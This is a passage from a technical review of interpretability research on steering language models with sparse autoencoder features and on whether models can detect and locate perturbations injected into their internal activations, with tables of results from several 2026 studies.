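A separate input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among the same 20. It can differ sharply from the output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 represented forms of the word "hair" and had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence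 about a girl's messy hair.

In the first half of the layers of both Gemma 2 models tested, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the middle layers scored low on both. A label based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore least useful for predicting the output in early layers, where perturbing the feature mostly changes how the model represents its input.

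Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. With a stricter cutoff of 0.9, the average number of representative tokens in a continuation of up to 20 tokens rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the outcome are based on the same tokens. The AxBench concepts give a more independent test, because a judge rates whole answers. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

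| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As Wu and colleagues reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| No filter, in the later study | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement over the original benchmark. It accounts for most of the gain at layer 20, but only 0.083 of the 0.330 gain at layer 31, where the later study had already reached 0.387 without it.

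Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a measure that needs no list of representative tokens. They take the $k$ most probable next tokens and compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They then amplify each feature and select the ones that change $C_k$ most. For example, if $k = 2$ and the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.05, $C_2$ rises from 1.15 to 1.55. Averaged over the three models, selecting features this way gave steering scores 52.52% higher than selecting them by output score.

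Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Selection may have contributed, because SAEs probably differ less in steering when researchers compare only their most effective features. Still, if two features are both known to affect the output, the result gives no reason to prefer the one with the clearer label.

How strongly a feature correlates with a behaviour also only partly predicts how well it steers that behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of choosing the features whose activations correlate best with the target behaviour didn't give the best set across several tasks and steering methods. Lower-ranked features often steered about as well as top-ranked ones when their directions resembled that of a linear probe for the behaviour. One concept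 may be split over several features, and a ranking can pick one of them and leave out the others.

### The same feature in different texts

An output score describes a feature's effect on one neutral prompt, but a test case may use many prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent a feature's effects are by removing it in up to 64 texts where it was active and recording how the logits of all tokens changed. They tested three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The comparison run also passed through the SAE, so reconstruction error couldn't account for the differences.

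Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn this into different logit changes in different texts. To measure how similar these changes are, the researchers averaged the cosine between them over all pairs of texts. If three texts give changes in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the cosines are 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.33. An average close to 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction across texts.

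Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which carry stable information such as the country a city belongs to, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. They found value-like features by searching for ones that change a city's country when swapped between prompts. For pointer-like features, they looked for ones that were active on at least 90% of examples in four tasks: copying, applying labels defined in the prompt, completing invented rules, and translating words.

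The pointer-like features mattered for these tasks. In the label task, removing nine features of one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity reduced it only to 93.6% on average. But single features rarely had effects in a consistent direction. The table leaves out features with too few usable texts and 26 country features that fitted less common patterns.

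| Features | Number | One fixed direction | A few shared dimensions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The result for pointer-like features makes sense because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different logits each time. So a label such as "copies an earlier word" can be accurate without predicting which token will change. Even among the country features, only 25 of 10,632 had one fixed direction. In the more structured cases, removing a country feature might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of related languages in another.

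These measurements come from one layer of one small model and cover only the removal of a feature's natural contribution. Adding a large amount of a feature could have more uniform effects, as Golden Gate Claude suggests. For smaller amounts, an experimenter who wants to predict a particular change in the output has to measure it on the prompts in question.

### Forecasting side effects

Measuring every feature on every prompt takes many runs. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether statistics available before steering could identify the features most likely to cause side effects. Duan took 300 features from each of four models, added each feature's decoder direction at the last token, and measured two kinds of side effect.

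The first was instability, which Duan measured by computing the cosine between each text's change in logits and the average change over all texts. A lower average cosine means a less consistent effect. The second was collateral change, the number of features in a later SAE whose values changed by more than 0.05.

The forecasts used how close a feature's decoder direction lies to those of other features (decoder crowding), how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits when passed directly to the unembedding matrix. A regression combined these statistics but did not use the size of the feature's activations. Duan fitted it on four-fifths of the features and used it to predict the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measurement, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking.

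| Model | Stability | Collateral change | Best single predictor of collateral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Decoder crowding (0.47) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on logits (0.39) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on logits (0.46) |

These moderate correlations are good enough to remove some poor candidates from a long list, but not to predict how a particular feature will behave. No single statistic worked best in every model, so the forecast needs refitting for each model and SAE.

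Duan then used the forecasts to pick groups of 25 to 32 features that should steer cleanly and equally large groups that should not, and tested both on new texts. In GPT-2 Small, the group predicted to steer cleanly had a stability of 0.610, compared with 0.538 for the other group, and caused 13% less collateral change relative to the size of the effect. In Pythia, only the gain in stability was reliable. In Llama, collateral change was about a quarter lower in the group predicted to steer cleanly (0.209 compared with 0.281), but stability barely differed. In Gemma, collateral change was only slightly lower, and the features predicted to steer cleanly were, if anything, less stable.

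The perturbations were also very small. Duan added each decoder direction with a multiplier of 1, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed a multiplier of 200 to change how a related Gemma model worded its output. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral change weakened when Duan doubled the strength. Predictions made from small perturbations may therefore fail at the strengths people use for steering.

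### How the response grows with size

A response curve shows how a perturbation's effect changes with its size. *Finding features in Transformers*, a research post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares such curves for three kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The experimenters altered the state at the last token in an early layer and measured how far this moved the state in the second-to-last layer.

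To separate direction from length, they turned the state towards the new direction without making it longer. For a state $h$ and a direction $u$ of length one at right angles to it, a turn by the angle $\theta$ gives

$$h' = \cos\theta\; h + \sin\theta\; \lVert h \rVert\, u$$

Turning $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$ by 20° towards $u = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives roughly $(2.82, 3.76, 1.74, 0.94)$. The length remains 5.1, and the state has moved by 1.77, or 35% of its length. The experimenters increased the angle in equal steps and plotted the response for each kind of direction:

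- Contrastive directions were differences between average states for 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as the same sentence beginnings in English and Mandarin. Others led from Python to Haskell and from male to female.
- SAE directions came from ten of the features most active on the prompt.
- Random directions were differences between states from randomly chosen web texts.

At small angles, SAE and random directions hardly changed the later state. Contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than SAE or random directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, including when the features were chosen from the whole dictionary or from the opposite class of prompts. The difference between contrastive directions and the other two remained when the experimenters added vectors without preserving length, measured changes in the output probabilities instead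 of the later state, or perturbed layer 8.

Earlier work from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found the flat start of the curve, called an activation plateau. One explanation assumes that models store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so every active feature also produces weak signals along others. Reacting to all these signals would cause constant errors, so training should lead the model to suppress them.

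A random vector resembles this kind of interference. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a vector of length 2 in a random direction typically has a component of only about $2/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.03, along any given direction. A vector of the same length along a feature that the model uses has a component of 2 in that feature's direction. If the model suppresses components below 0.5, for instance, it filters out the random vector but responds to the feature vector.

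The curves fit this account but don't establish it, because a model could be robust to small changes for other reasons. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that, in six models, contrastive directions for single concepts had a larger effect than mixtures of such directions. If the models merely responded to anything derived from contrasting prompts, there would be less reason to expect the single-concept directions to have a larger effect.

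The weak results for SAE features may also depend on the layer. The main experiments perturbed layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. In the Gemma models that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov studied, features at such depths had output scores near zero, while later ones often had strong effects. The contrast between English and Mandarin is also unusually broad, since a change of language affects almost every following token. The type of SAE matters too, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that features from sparser SAEs changed the model's output more.

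A vector's length is therefore a poor predictor of how much it disturbs the model in a test. A random control vector of the same length may still be on the plateau when the concept vector has left it, which supports Ferrara's preference for impact matching.

A perturbation of a given size can turn a state or change its length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared the two in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For small displacements of equal size, turning the state increased the model's prediction error up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length did. On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, changing the length did more damage. Other architectures showed a different pattern, so neither the angle nor the change in length will rank perturbations correctly for every task.

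### Breakdown at high strength

When a perturbation exceeds the useful range, a model usually repeats itself before it produces complete nonsense. Automatic checks can miss this early repetition. The usual detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined flags an answer if it is almost empty, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a long run of the same character, but not if it keeps rephrasing the same sentence.

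They therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "I ponder and I ponder" has three different words out of five, so its diversity is 0.6. They divided each result by its value without steering. They counted an answer as intact only if its diversity was above 0.6 and no sequence of five tokens appeared twice. The table gives their doses as fractions of the average state length on the prompts.

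| Model and dose | Fraction of state length | Diversity relative to normal | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, −200 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, +10 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, +500 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, +400 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, −400 | 0.52 | 0.36 | – |

The detector flagged none of the Qwen answers in the third row, although seven out of eight were not intact. Qwen also breaks down at nearly the same fraction at which Llama remains fluent. This may be partly because the average state length includes the prompt. In Qwen, states on generated tokens had a length of only about 840, so a dose of 500 was closer to 60% of the state it changed.

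A perturbation's direction also affects the kind of damage it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing only one at the same coefficient left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of some ingredients. They compared this with perturbations that changed the states' length and direction by about the same amount.

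| Perturbation | New length divided by old | Cosine with the old state | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 |
| One feature, double the dose | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 |

Five other sets of three features often caused loops but produced no such codes in 360 answers. The evidence comes from only seven answers, and the search patterns closely match their codes, so the search may understate other kinds of damage. The Gemma result is more convincing because it uses the general detector. Raising three features together ruined 58.3% of answers to unrelated prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length.

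Pushing a feature in both directions can separate its intended effect from general damage. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, their SAE learns from a layer chosen by how much its state affects the prediction. They selected features that were more active on helpful or on harmful answers, then raised or lowered them by 10. GPT-4o compared each steered answer with the original, and the table shows how often it preferred the steered one.

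| Change to the features | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful ones raised | 62.5% | 46.0% | 26.0% |
| Helpful ones lowered | 35.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| Harmful ones raised | 35.7% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful ones lowered | 62.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With ScopeSAE, reversing the sign of the change reversed the preference, as expected from the labels. With the TopK SAE, both raising and lowering the helpful features made the answers worse, which suggests general damage. The test used 50 prompts for each feature and direction, so each rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

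A strength of 10 is moderate in this setup. ScopeSAE first rescales every state so that its 2,048 coordinates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so each state has a length of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45. A perturbation of strength 10 is therefore 22% of that length, and one of strength 20 would be 44%, close to the fraction at which Gemma's text became incoherent. As Zeng and colleagues increased the strength, side effects grew least with ScopeSAE.

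Part of the damage in the TopK result may come from imperfect reconstruction rather than the size of the added vector, because Zeng and colleagues left out the reconstruction error when they wrote the altered state back into the model.

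## Asking a model where it was perturbed

Asking where a change was made avoids the general shift towards "yes" that undermined yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B, because every possible answer is a location. Hahami and colleagues, who found that shift, also added a concept vector to one of ten sentences and asked the same model which sentence it was. The model was right in up to 88% of trials when the vector was injected at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing, but it did no better than chance when the vector was injected at layer 11 or later.

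In an earlier study, the prompt started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model could not deny a change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, let the model deny a change and then searched for the attention heads that produce its answer.

### Ten labelled tokens

Each prompt lists ten single-token words, such as "assess", "explore" and "visualize", labeled 0 to 9. In an injected run, a hook adds a concept vector to the residual stream at one of these words. Clean runs use the same text without the added vector. The model must answer with a label or "none". Zou and colleagues take the one of these eleven answers with the highest logit at the first output position, so the model can't infer the injection from its own earlier output, and scoring doesn't require a judge.

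They also used letters and number words as labels, and repeated all three versions with the labels shuffled. A model that had only learned a fixed label for each place in the list would fail the shuffled versions.

The dose $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the altered word's own state. For each model, the researchers tried every layer with doses from 1 to 8 and kept the combination at which the model identified the most positions correctly. Layers in the table are numbered from zero.

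| Model | Layer | $\alpha$ | Correct position, digits in order | Correct position, average of six label sets | "None" in clean runs, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 36 | 3 | 48.3% | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 32 | 6 | 71.6% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 of 48 | 5 | 84.2% | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing uniformly among the eleven answers would give 9.1% accuracy. Zou and colleagues use a baseline of 10%, which assumes a guess among the ten positions. Every model exceeded this baseline with every label set.

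These are large perturbations. If the vector is at right angles to the state, an $\alpha$ of 3 shrinks the word's original contents to 32% of their former size after Norm, and an $\alpha$ of 6 shrinks them to 16%, so the next layer receives mostly the concept vector at that position.

The accuracies were also measured on unusually favourable concepts. After fixing the dose, the researchers screened the models' English vocabulary in two rounds, kept the 300 concepts that each model located best and used 100 of them as the test set. For a sample of the lowest-ranked concepts from the second round, accuracy with ordered digits was 1.7% in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma.

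With shuffled digits, Llama also named a position in 26 of 30 clean prompts, so when it reports a change, that is little evidence that there was one. Its answers in that version still contain information about the location, since it was right in 35.7% of injected runs.

### Gate heads and router heads

To find out how the models arrive at a position, Zou and colleagues compared the states at the last prompt token across layers. In the middle layers, these states already differed depending on whether the model would go on to name a position or answer "none". They split into ten groups matching the injected positions later and quite suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma.

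They therefore looked for two kinds of head. For the first, they searched the four to eight layers before the split and used training to select exactly 32 heads, which is 3% to 4% of all heads in the model. The training favoured heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into a clean run, made the model prefer a position over "none". They trained a second selection in the opposite direction, copying outputs from a clean run into an injected one. They always copied outputs at the last prompt token. The two selections shared 16 to 18 heads, which the researchers call gate heads.

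On new concepts and new words, copying gate-head outputs into clean runs raised the share of answers that named a position from 10.6% to 41.8% in Qwen, 37.2% to 69.3% in Llama and 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma. Because the heads were selected for this effect during training, the controls matter more than the effect. Random sets of equally many heads from the same layers changed the answers less. The gate heads were selected using only ordered digits, but they also worked with the other five label sets.

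The second kind of head was easier to find. The researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its value from the clean run and measured how many correct positions the model lost. Most replacements made no difference. The largest losses came from one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma. These router heads are all in the layer where the ten groups appear.

In injected runs, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word than they do in clean runs. This extra attention goes to that token rather than the altered word itself, so the perturbation has already affected the next position by this layer. To test whether the heads' attention determines the answer, the researchers injected a vector at one word and forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different word. Qwen then named the different word in 63.2% of trials and the altered one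 in 1.6%. For Llama, the figures were 70.0% and 3.9%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, at 36.0% and 27.6%, and with ordered digits Gemma still named the altered word more often.

The next table shows how the two kinds of head work together. It gives the share of "none" answers in injected runs when the researchers set the outputs of one or both kinds.

| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
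|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injected values | Clean values | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Clean values | Unchanged | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Clean values | Injected values | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Clean values | Clean values | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

When the gate heads are set to their clean values, the models mostly answer "none", even if the router heads receive outputs that specify a location. Setting the router heads to their clean values raises the share of "none" answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, so they also have some influence on whether a model reports a change.

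In a final combination, a clean run received the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. Qwen and Gemma answered "none" in most of the remaining trials, while Llama also often named one of the eight other words.

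The gate heads also help explain why the models locate some concepts so much better than others. An injection changes the keys that these heads compare with their queries. For the best-located concepts, the largest change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as big as for poorly located ones, but the queries responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. At the token after the altered word, the resulting change in attention score was 1.76 to 5.31 times as large. Altered values also change each gate head's output. Removing the five main components of that change reduced the share of correct positions from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama, so the account fits Llama less well.

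### Nine sentences in OLMo 3

A model may fail to name where it was perturbed because the information never reaches the point where it answers, or because the information arrives but the model doesn't use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to separate these cases in OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model whose developers published weights from many points in training.

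The prompt contains nine short sentences, a note that one or more may have been altered "from the inside", and a question about which one was. A hook adds the same vector to every word token in one sentence. The vector represents a concept such as "umbrellas" in half the trials and is a random direction in the rest. The model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit, so the model can't answer "none" and chance accuracy is 11.1%. The probe uses the residual state at the last token before the answer to predict which sentence was altered.

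Rubin and colleagues measure the dose as a multiple of the typical state length at the injection layer, defined as the median over the sentence tokens of an unaltered prompt. Hahami and colleagues got their best result by adding a vector of length 5 to states with a typical length of about 2.5, which is a dose of about 2 on this scale.

| OLMo 3 32B, strength 4 | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
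|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, probes could read the location almost perfectly while the model answered at chance. By the end of pretraining, which took more than four trillion tokens, the model could use most of this information. Part of the gap between the probes and the model may arise because each probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. The researchers chose layer 0 and strength 4 after looking at the results, because that setting gave the released model its highest score. The drop at layer 6 shows that results from a single setting can be misleading.

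Even an untrained network carries some of this information. In one, the probe found the right sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In three further networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues removed the instructions and the question. At strength 8, a probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. When they blocked later positions from attending to the altered sentence, the change disappeared from those positions entirely.

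These results bear on Lindsey's question of why a model can notice injections when it never encountered any in training. Attention spreads a trace of the perturbation by default, and pretraining on ordinary text seems to be enough for the model to use that trace.

The study doesn't establish how training changes the way the trace spreads when no question is asked. In the trained model, the probe scored 14.3% immediately after the list even with no injection. The researchers couldn't explain why this was above chance, and they drew no conclusions from this comparison of the model before and after training.

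### A gate made of MLP features

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a different account of how a model comes to report a change. It studies Gemma-3-27B with yes-or-no trials like Lindsey's, injecting at layer 37 of 62. No single attention head was important, and disabling whole attention layers one at a time barely affected detection. The MLP at layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

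The researchers looked inside the MLPs using transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, whose features are much like those of an SAE. Some features in the later layers, called gates, push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and they weaken as the injection grows stronger in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, which the paper calls evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates. Each responds to only some concepts, and no small group of them is essential.

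Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when the main gate features were reset to their values from runs without an injection. The paper calls this ablation, but it makes the features more active, because they are strongest when there is no injection. In runs without an injection, giving the features their values from runs with one made the model falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

Both accounts include a stage that suppresses the report by default, and in both the content of the report depends largely on other components. The accounts place this stage in different parts of the model, perhaps because the tasks differ. Zou and colleagues alter one early token, so only attention can carry information about the change to the last position, where the model answers. Lindsey's trials also apply the vector at that last position, where an MLP can respond to it directly.

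The two studies also used different tests. Replacing 32 heads at once can reveal an effect that removing one head or one layer would miss if other heads carry the same signal. Zou and colleagues did not examine MLPs, so their gate heads might act through gate features like those in Gemma-3-27B. Neither study tested both gate heads and gate features in the same task.

The two lines of work also seem to disagree about training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the base version of Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, detection first exceeded false alarms after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later training stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet the OLMo 3 base model could already locate an altered sentence.

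These findings are compatible because a model can locate a perturbation just by ranking the correct option above the others, while a "yes" is useful only if the model also answers "no" when nothing was perturbed. Later training also seems to suppress correct reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection at a lower perturbation strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

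### An internal state or an unusual token

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection. The input must not reveal the answer, and success must require the model to represent that it is in a particular state, not merely to be in it. Keeping the text fixed meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because a model could find the right position in a simpler way. An altered token's unusual keys might attract attention, and the model might then name whichever item attracts the most.

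Good evidence supports the first half of this route. In a five-sentence version of their test, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 and compared attention from the last token with and without the injection. In every trial, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The researchers conclude that the model locates perturbations with the same general machinery it uses for ordinary text.

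If models identified the altered item only because they attend to unusual items, they should also pick it when asked unrelated questions. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested this on eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences and perturbed the activations for one of them at every layer, by adding Gaussian noise or setting random entries to zero (dropout). When asked which sentence had been perturbed, all the models were about 80% accurate or better, and most were perfect at some perturbation strengths.

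The researchers then disturbed one of two sentences in the same way but asked an easy question about their content, such as which one was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer in half the trials, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Qwen3-32B could locate the disturbance perfectly at strengths where it still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. The model therefore uses the disturbance when asked to locate it, rather than choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. But this control doesn't show whether the model takes "perturbed" to mean a change to its activations or just anything odd about the sentence.

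Zou and colleagues tested whether an out-of-place word alone could produce the effect. They left the activations unchanged and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word or a random one. The models picked the replaced word in only 1% to 11% of trials, so it was not enough. However, a random word in a list of words is only mildly strange, and it disturbs the model's states far less than adding a vector several times their length.

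Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in 0%. The models reported changes about as often as in clean runs, or slightly less often. A rule that responds to unusually long states would have detected these injections, so the result is evidence against one of the simplest explanations, that the models follow such a rule. Zou and colleagues argue that it is also evidence against a generic anomaly detector.

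That conclusion is too strong, because models in other experiments could locate perturbations with no meaning. OLMo 3 picked the right sentence in 32.6% of trials with random directions at layer 6, compared with 42.8% for concept vectors. Llama-3.1-8B failed with random vectors at a single token but could locate noise in whole sentences. In both successes, the perturbation covered many tokens. Zou and colleagues also selected a layer, dose and concepts that worked well with concept vectors, but made no comparable selection for random ones. Their models could also answer "none", which may hide a weak preference for the right position. Comparing only the ten position labels would reveal any such preference.

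Zou and colleagues see the gate as evidence for the second condition. If the perturbation translated directly into a label, supplying the location through the router heads should be enough to produce a report, and it isn't. But a simple threshold that doesn't represent the model's own state would behave the same way. Suppose "none" has a logit of 5 and each of the ten position labels has a logit of 1. An injection at the sixth word adds 3 to its label through the router heads and 5 to all ten labels through the gate heads, so the sixth label wins with 9. Without the gate heads, it has only 4, and the model answers "none". Without the router heads, all ten labels have 6, so the model names a position but has no basis for choosing one.

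Part of the disagreement is over how to define introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if an internal change causes the report and doesn't translate directly into the answer. On the stricter definition, naming the correct position shows that a trace of the perturbation reached the answer and that the model could use it. A more direct test would put a visible oddity, such as a garbled word, at one position and an injection at another, and ask the model about each separately. A model that only detects unusual items would tend to give the same answer to both questions.

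## One test procedure for all three kinds of site

The experiments so far used different prompts, doses and scores, so their findings for residual states, attention heads and SAE features are hard to compare. Ferrara's Open-Weight Masked Introspection (OWMI), published in August 2026, applies a single procedure to all three while the model works on ordinary benchmark questions. None of the eight open-weight models tested, which have 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, distinguished altered from unaltered runs by more than a negligible margin. The evidence for this is much stronger in the residual stream than in heads or features.

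### From a benchmark question to a score

The questions come from twelve existing benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic and HumanEval for programming. Each one goes through seven steps:

1. Load the question and put its prompt and answer into a standard format.
2. Run the model normally and record its answer.
3. Choose an object inside the model and an operator.
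4. Run the model again with the alteration.
5. Ask the model about the change.
6. Score the benchmark answer, the effect of the alteration and the model's report separately.
7. Combine the scores by model, benchmark, object, operator, layer, question type and random seed.

At a residual-stream site, the hook changes the state that one layer passes to the next. For a head, it changes only that head's slice of the vector entering the output matrix. For an SAE feature, it changes the feature's value and leaves the reconstruction error as it was. The software can zero, scale, add noise to or replace the value at a site. In the test that covered all three kinds of site, Ferrara zeroed residual states, weakened heads and suppressed features.

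During prompt processing, the hooks in half of the design stay active while the model reads the question about the alteration. In the other half, they stop before that question, because an ongoing alteration could change how the model interprets it.

The second condition works only if some trace of the alteration remains when the model is asked the question. According to Ferrara, the software appends the question to the benchmark prompt and does not yet preserve the altered state for later use. If it therefore reprocesses the whole prompt without the hook, the altered and sham runs are identical, and the model has nothing to detect. About half the pairs could then bring the result closer to chance.

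The model answers up to five types of question:

| Type | What the model has to state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether its computation changed | Near chance |
| Confidence | How sure it is of that answer | A signal in one model |
| Localization | Which layer changed | Mostly refusals |
| Characterization | What kind of thing changed | Near chance |
| Reconstruction | What the change took away | Not scored |

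In 967 of 1,184 altered runs with the localization question, the model answered that it could not name a layer, and only 88 answers contained a number. Identifying the layer is harder than identifying an altered sentence, because nothing in the prompt corresponds to a layer. The reconstruction question had no known correct answer, because nobody knows which concept, if any, the model should name after a state is zeroed or an uninterpreted feature is suppressed.

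Ferrara also planned to ask some questions after a delay and to let some models comment without being asked. So far, the delayed version only hides the benchmark question from the model, without any actual delay. The spontaneous version produced 1,344 reflections but no pair that could be scored.

### Shams, matched perturbations and an outside reader

The first control is the paired sham run. The second is an impact-matched random perturbation, which disturbs the output as much as the tested alteration does. To measure the disturbance, Ferrara compares the next-token probabilities with and without the alteration, $q$ and $p$, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

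$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69, using natural logarithms), when they have no token in common. With two possible tokens, a change from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.10, and a change from 50/50 to certainty gives 0.22. Ferrara averages the divergence over the positions of the prompt and adjusts the length of the random vector until its average divergence matches that of the tested alteration.

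The matching worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the random perturbation reached 0.231 against a target of 0.234. Both values are large, since they exceed the change from an even choice to certainty in the two-token example. For Mistral-7B, it reached 0.080 against a target of 0.057, an overshoot that Ferrara puts at 41.2% in *OWMI*, the software's documentation page. Mistral's control therefore tests whether the model can distinguish the chosen alteration from a more disruptive one. The other six models received random directions of length one, whose effects were not matched to a target.

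The third control is a text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that reads the visible text and answers the same question in the third person. If the alteration garbles the output, the observer can detect that from the text, so the altered model could also report it correctly without using its internal state. The full design uses the best of three observers: the same model, a stronger model and a classifier trained on outputs.

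The only observer in the main tests was the same model. In the immediate version, the model has not produced any output, so the observer gets only the benchmark question. Relying on this weak observer doesn't undermine a negative result, but a positive result would have needed tests with the stronger observers as well.

### Two measures of discrimination

Let $H$ be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and $F$ the share of sham runs in which it does. The first measure is

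$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. With 30% hits and 10% false alarms, the positions are −0.52 and −1.28, so $d' = 0.76$. A model that always answers "yes" has the same rate in both conditions and gets 0. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite positions, so Ferrara replaces them with $1/(2N)$ and $1 - 1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of trials.

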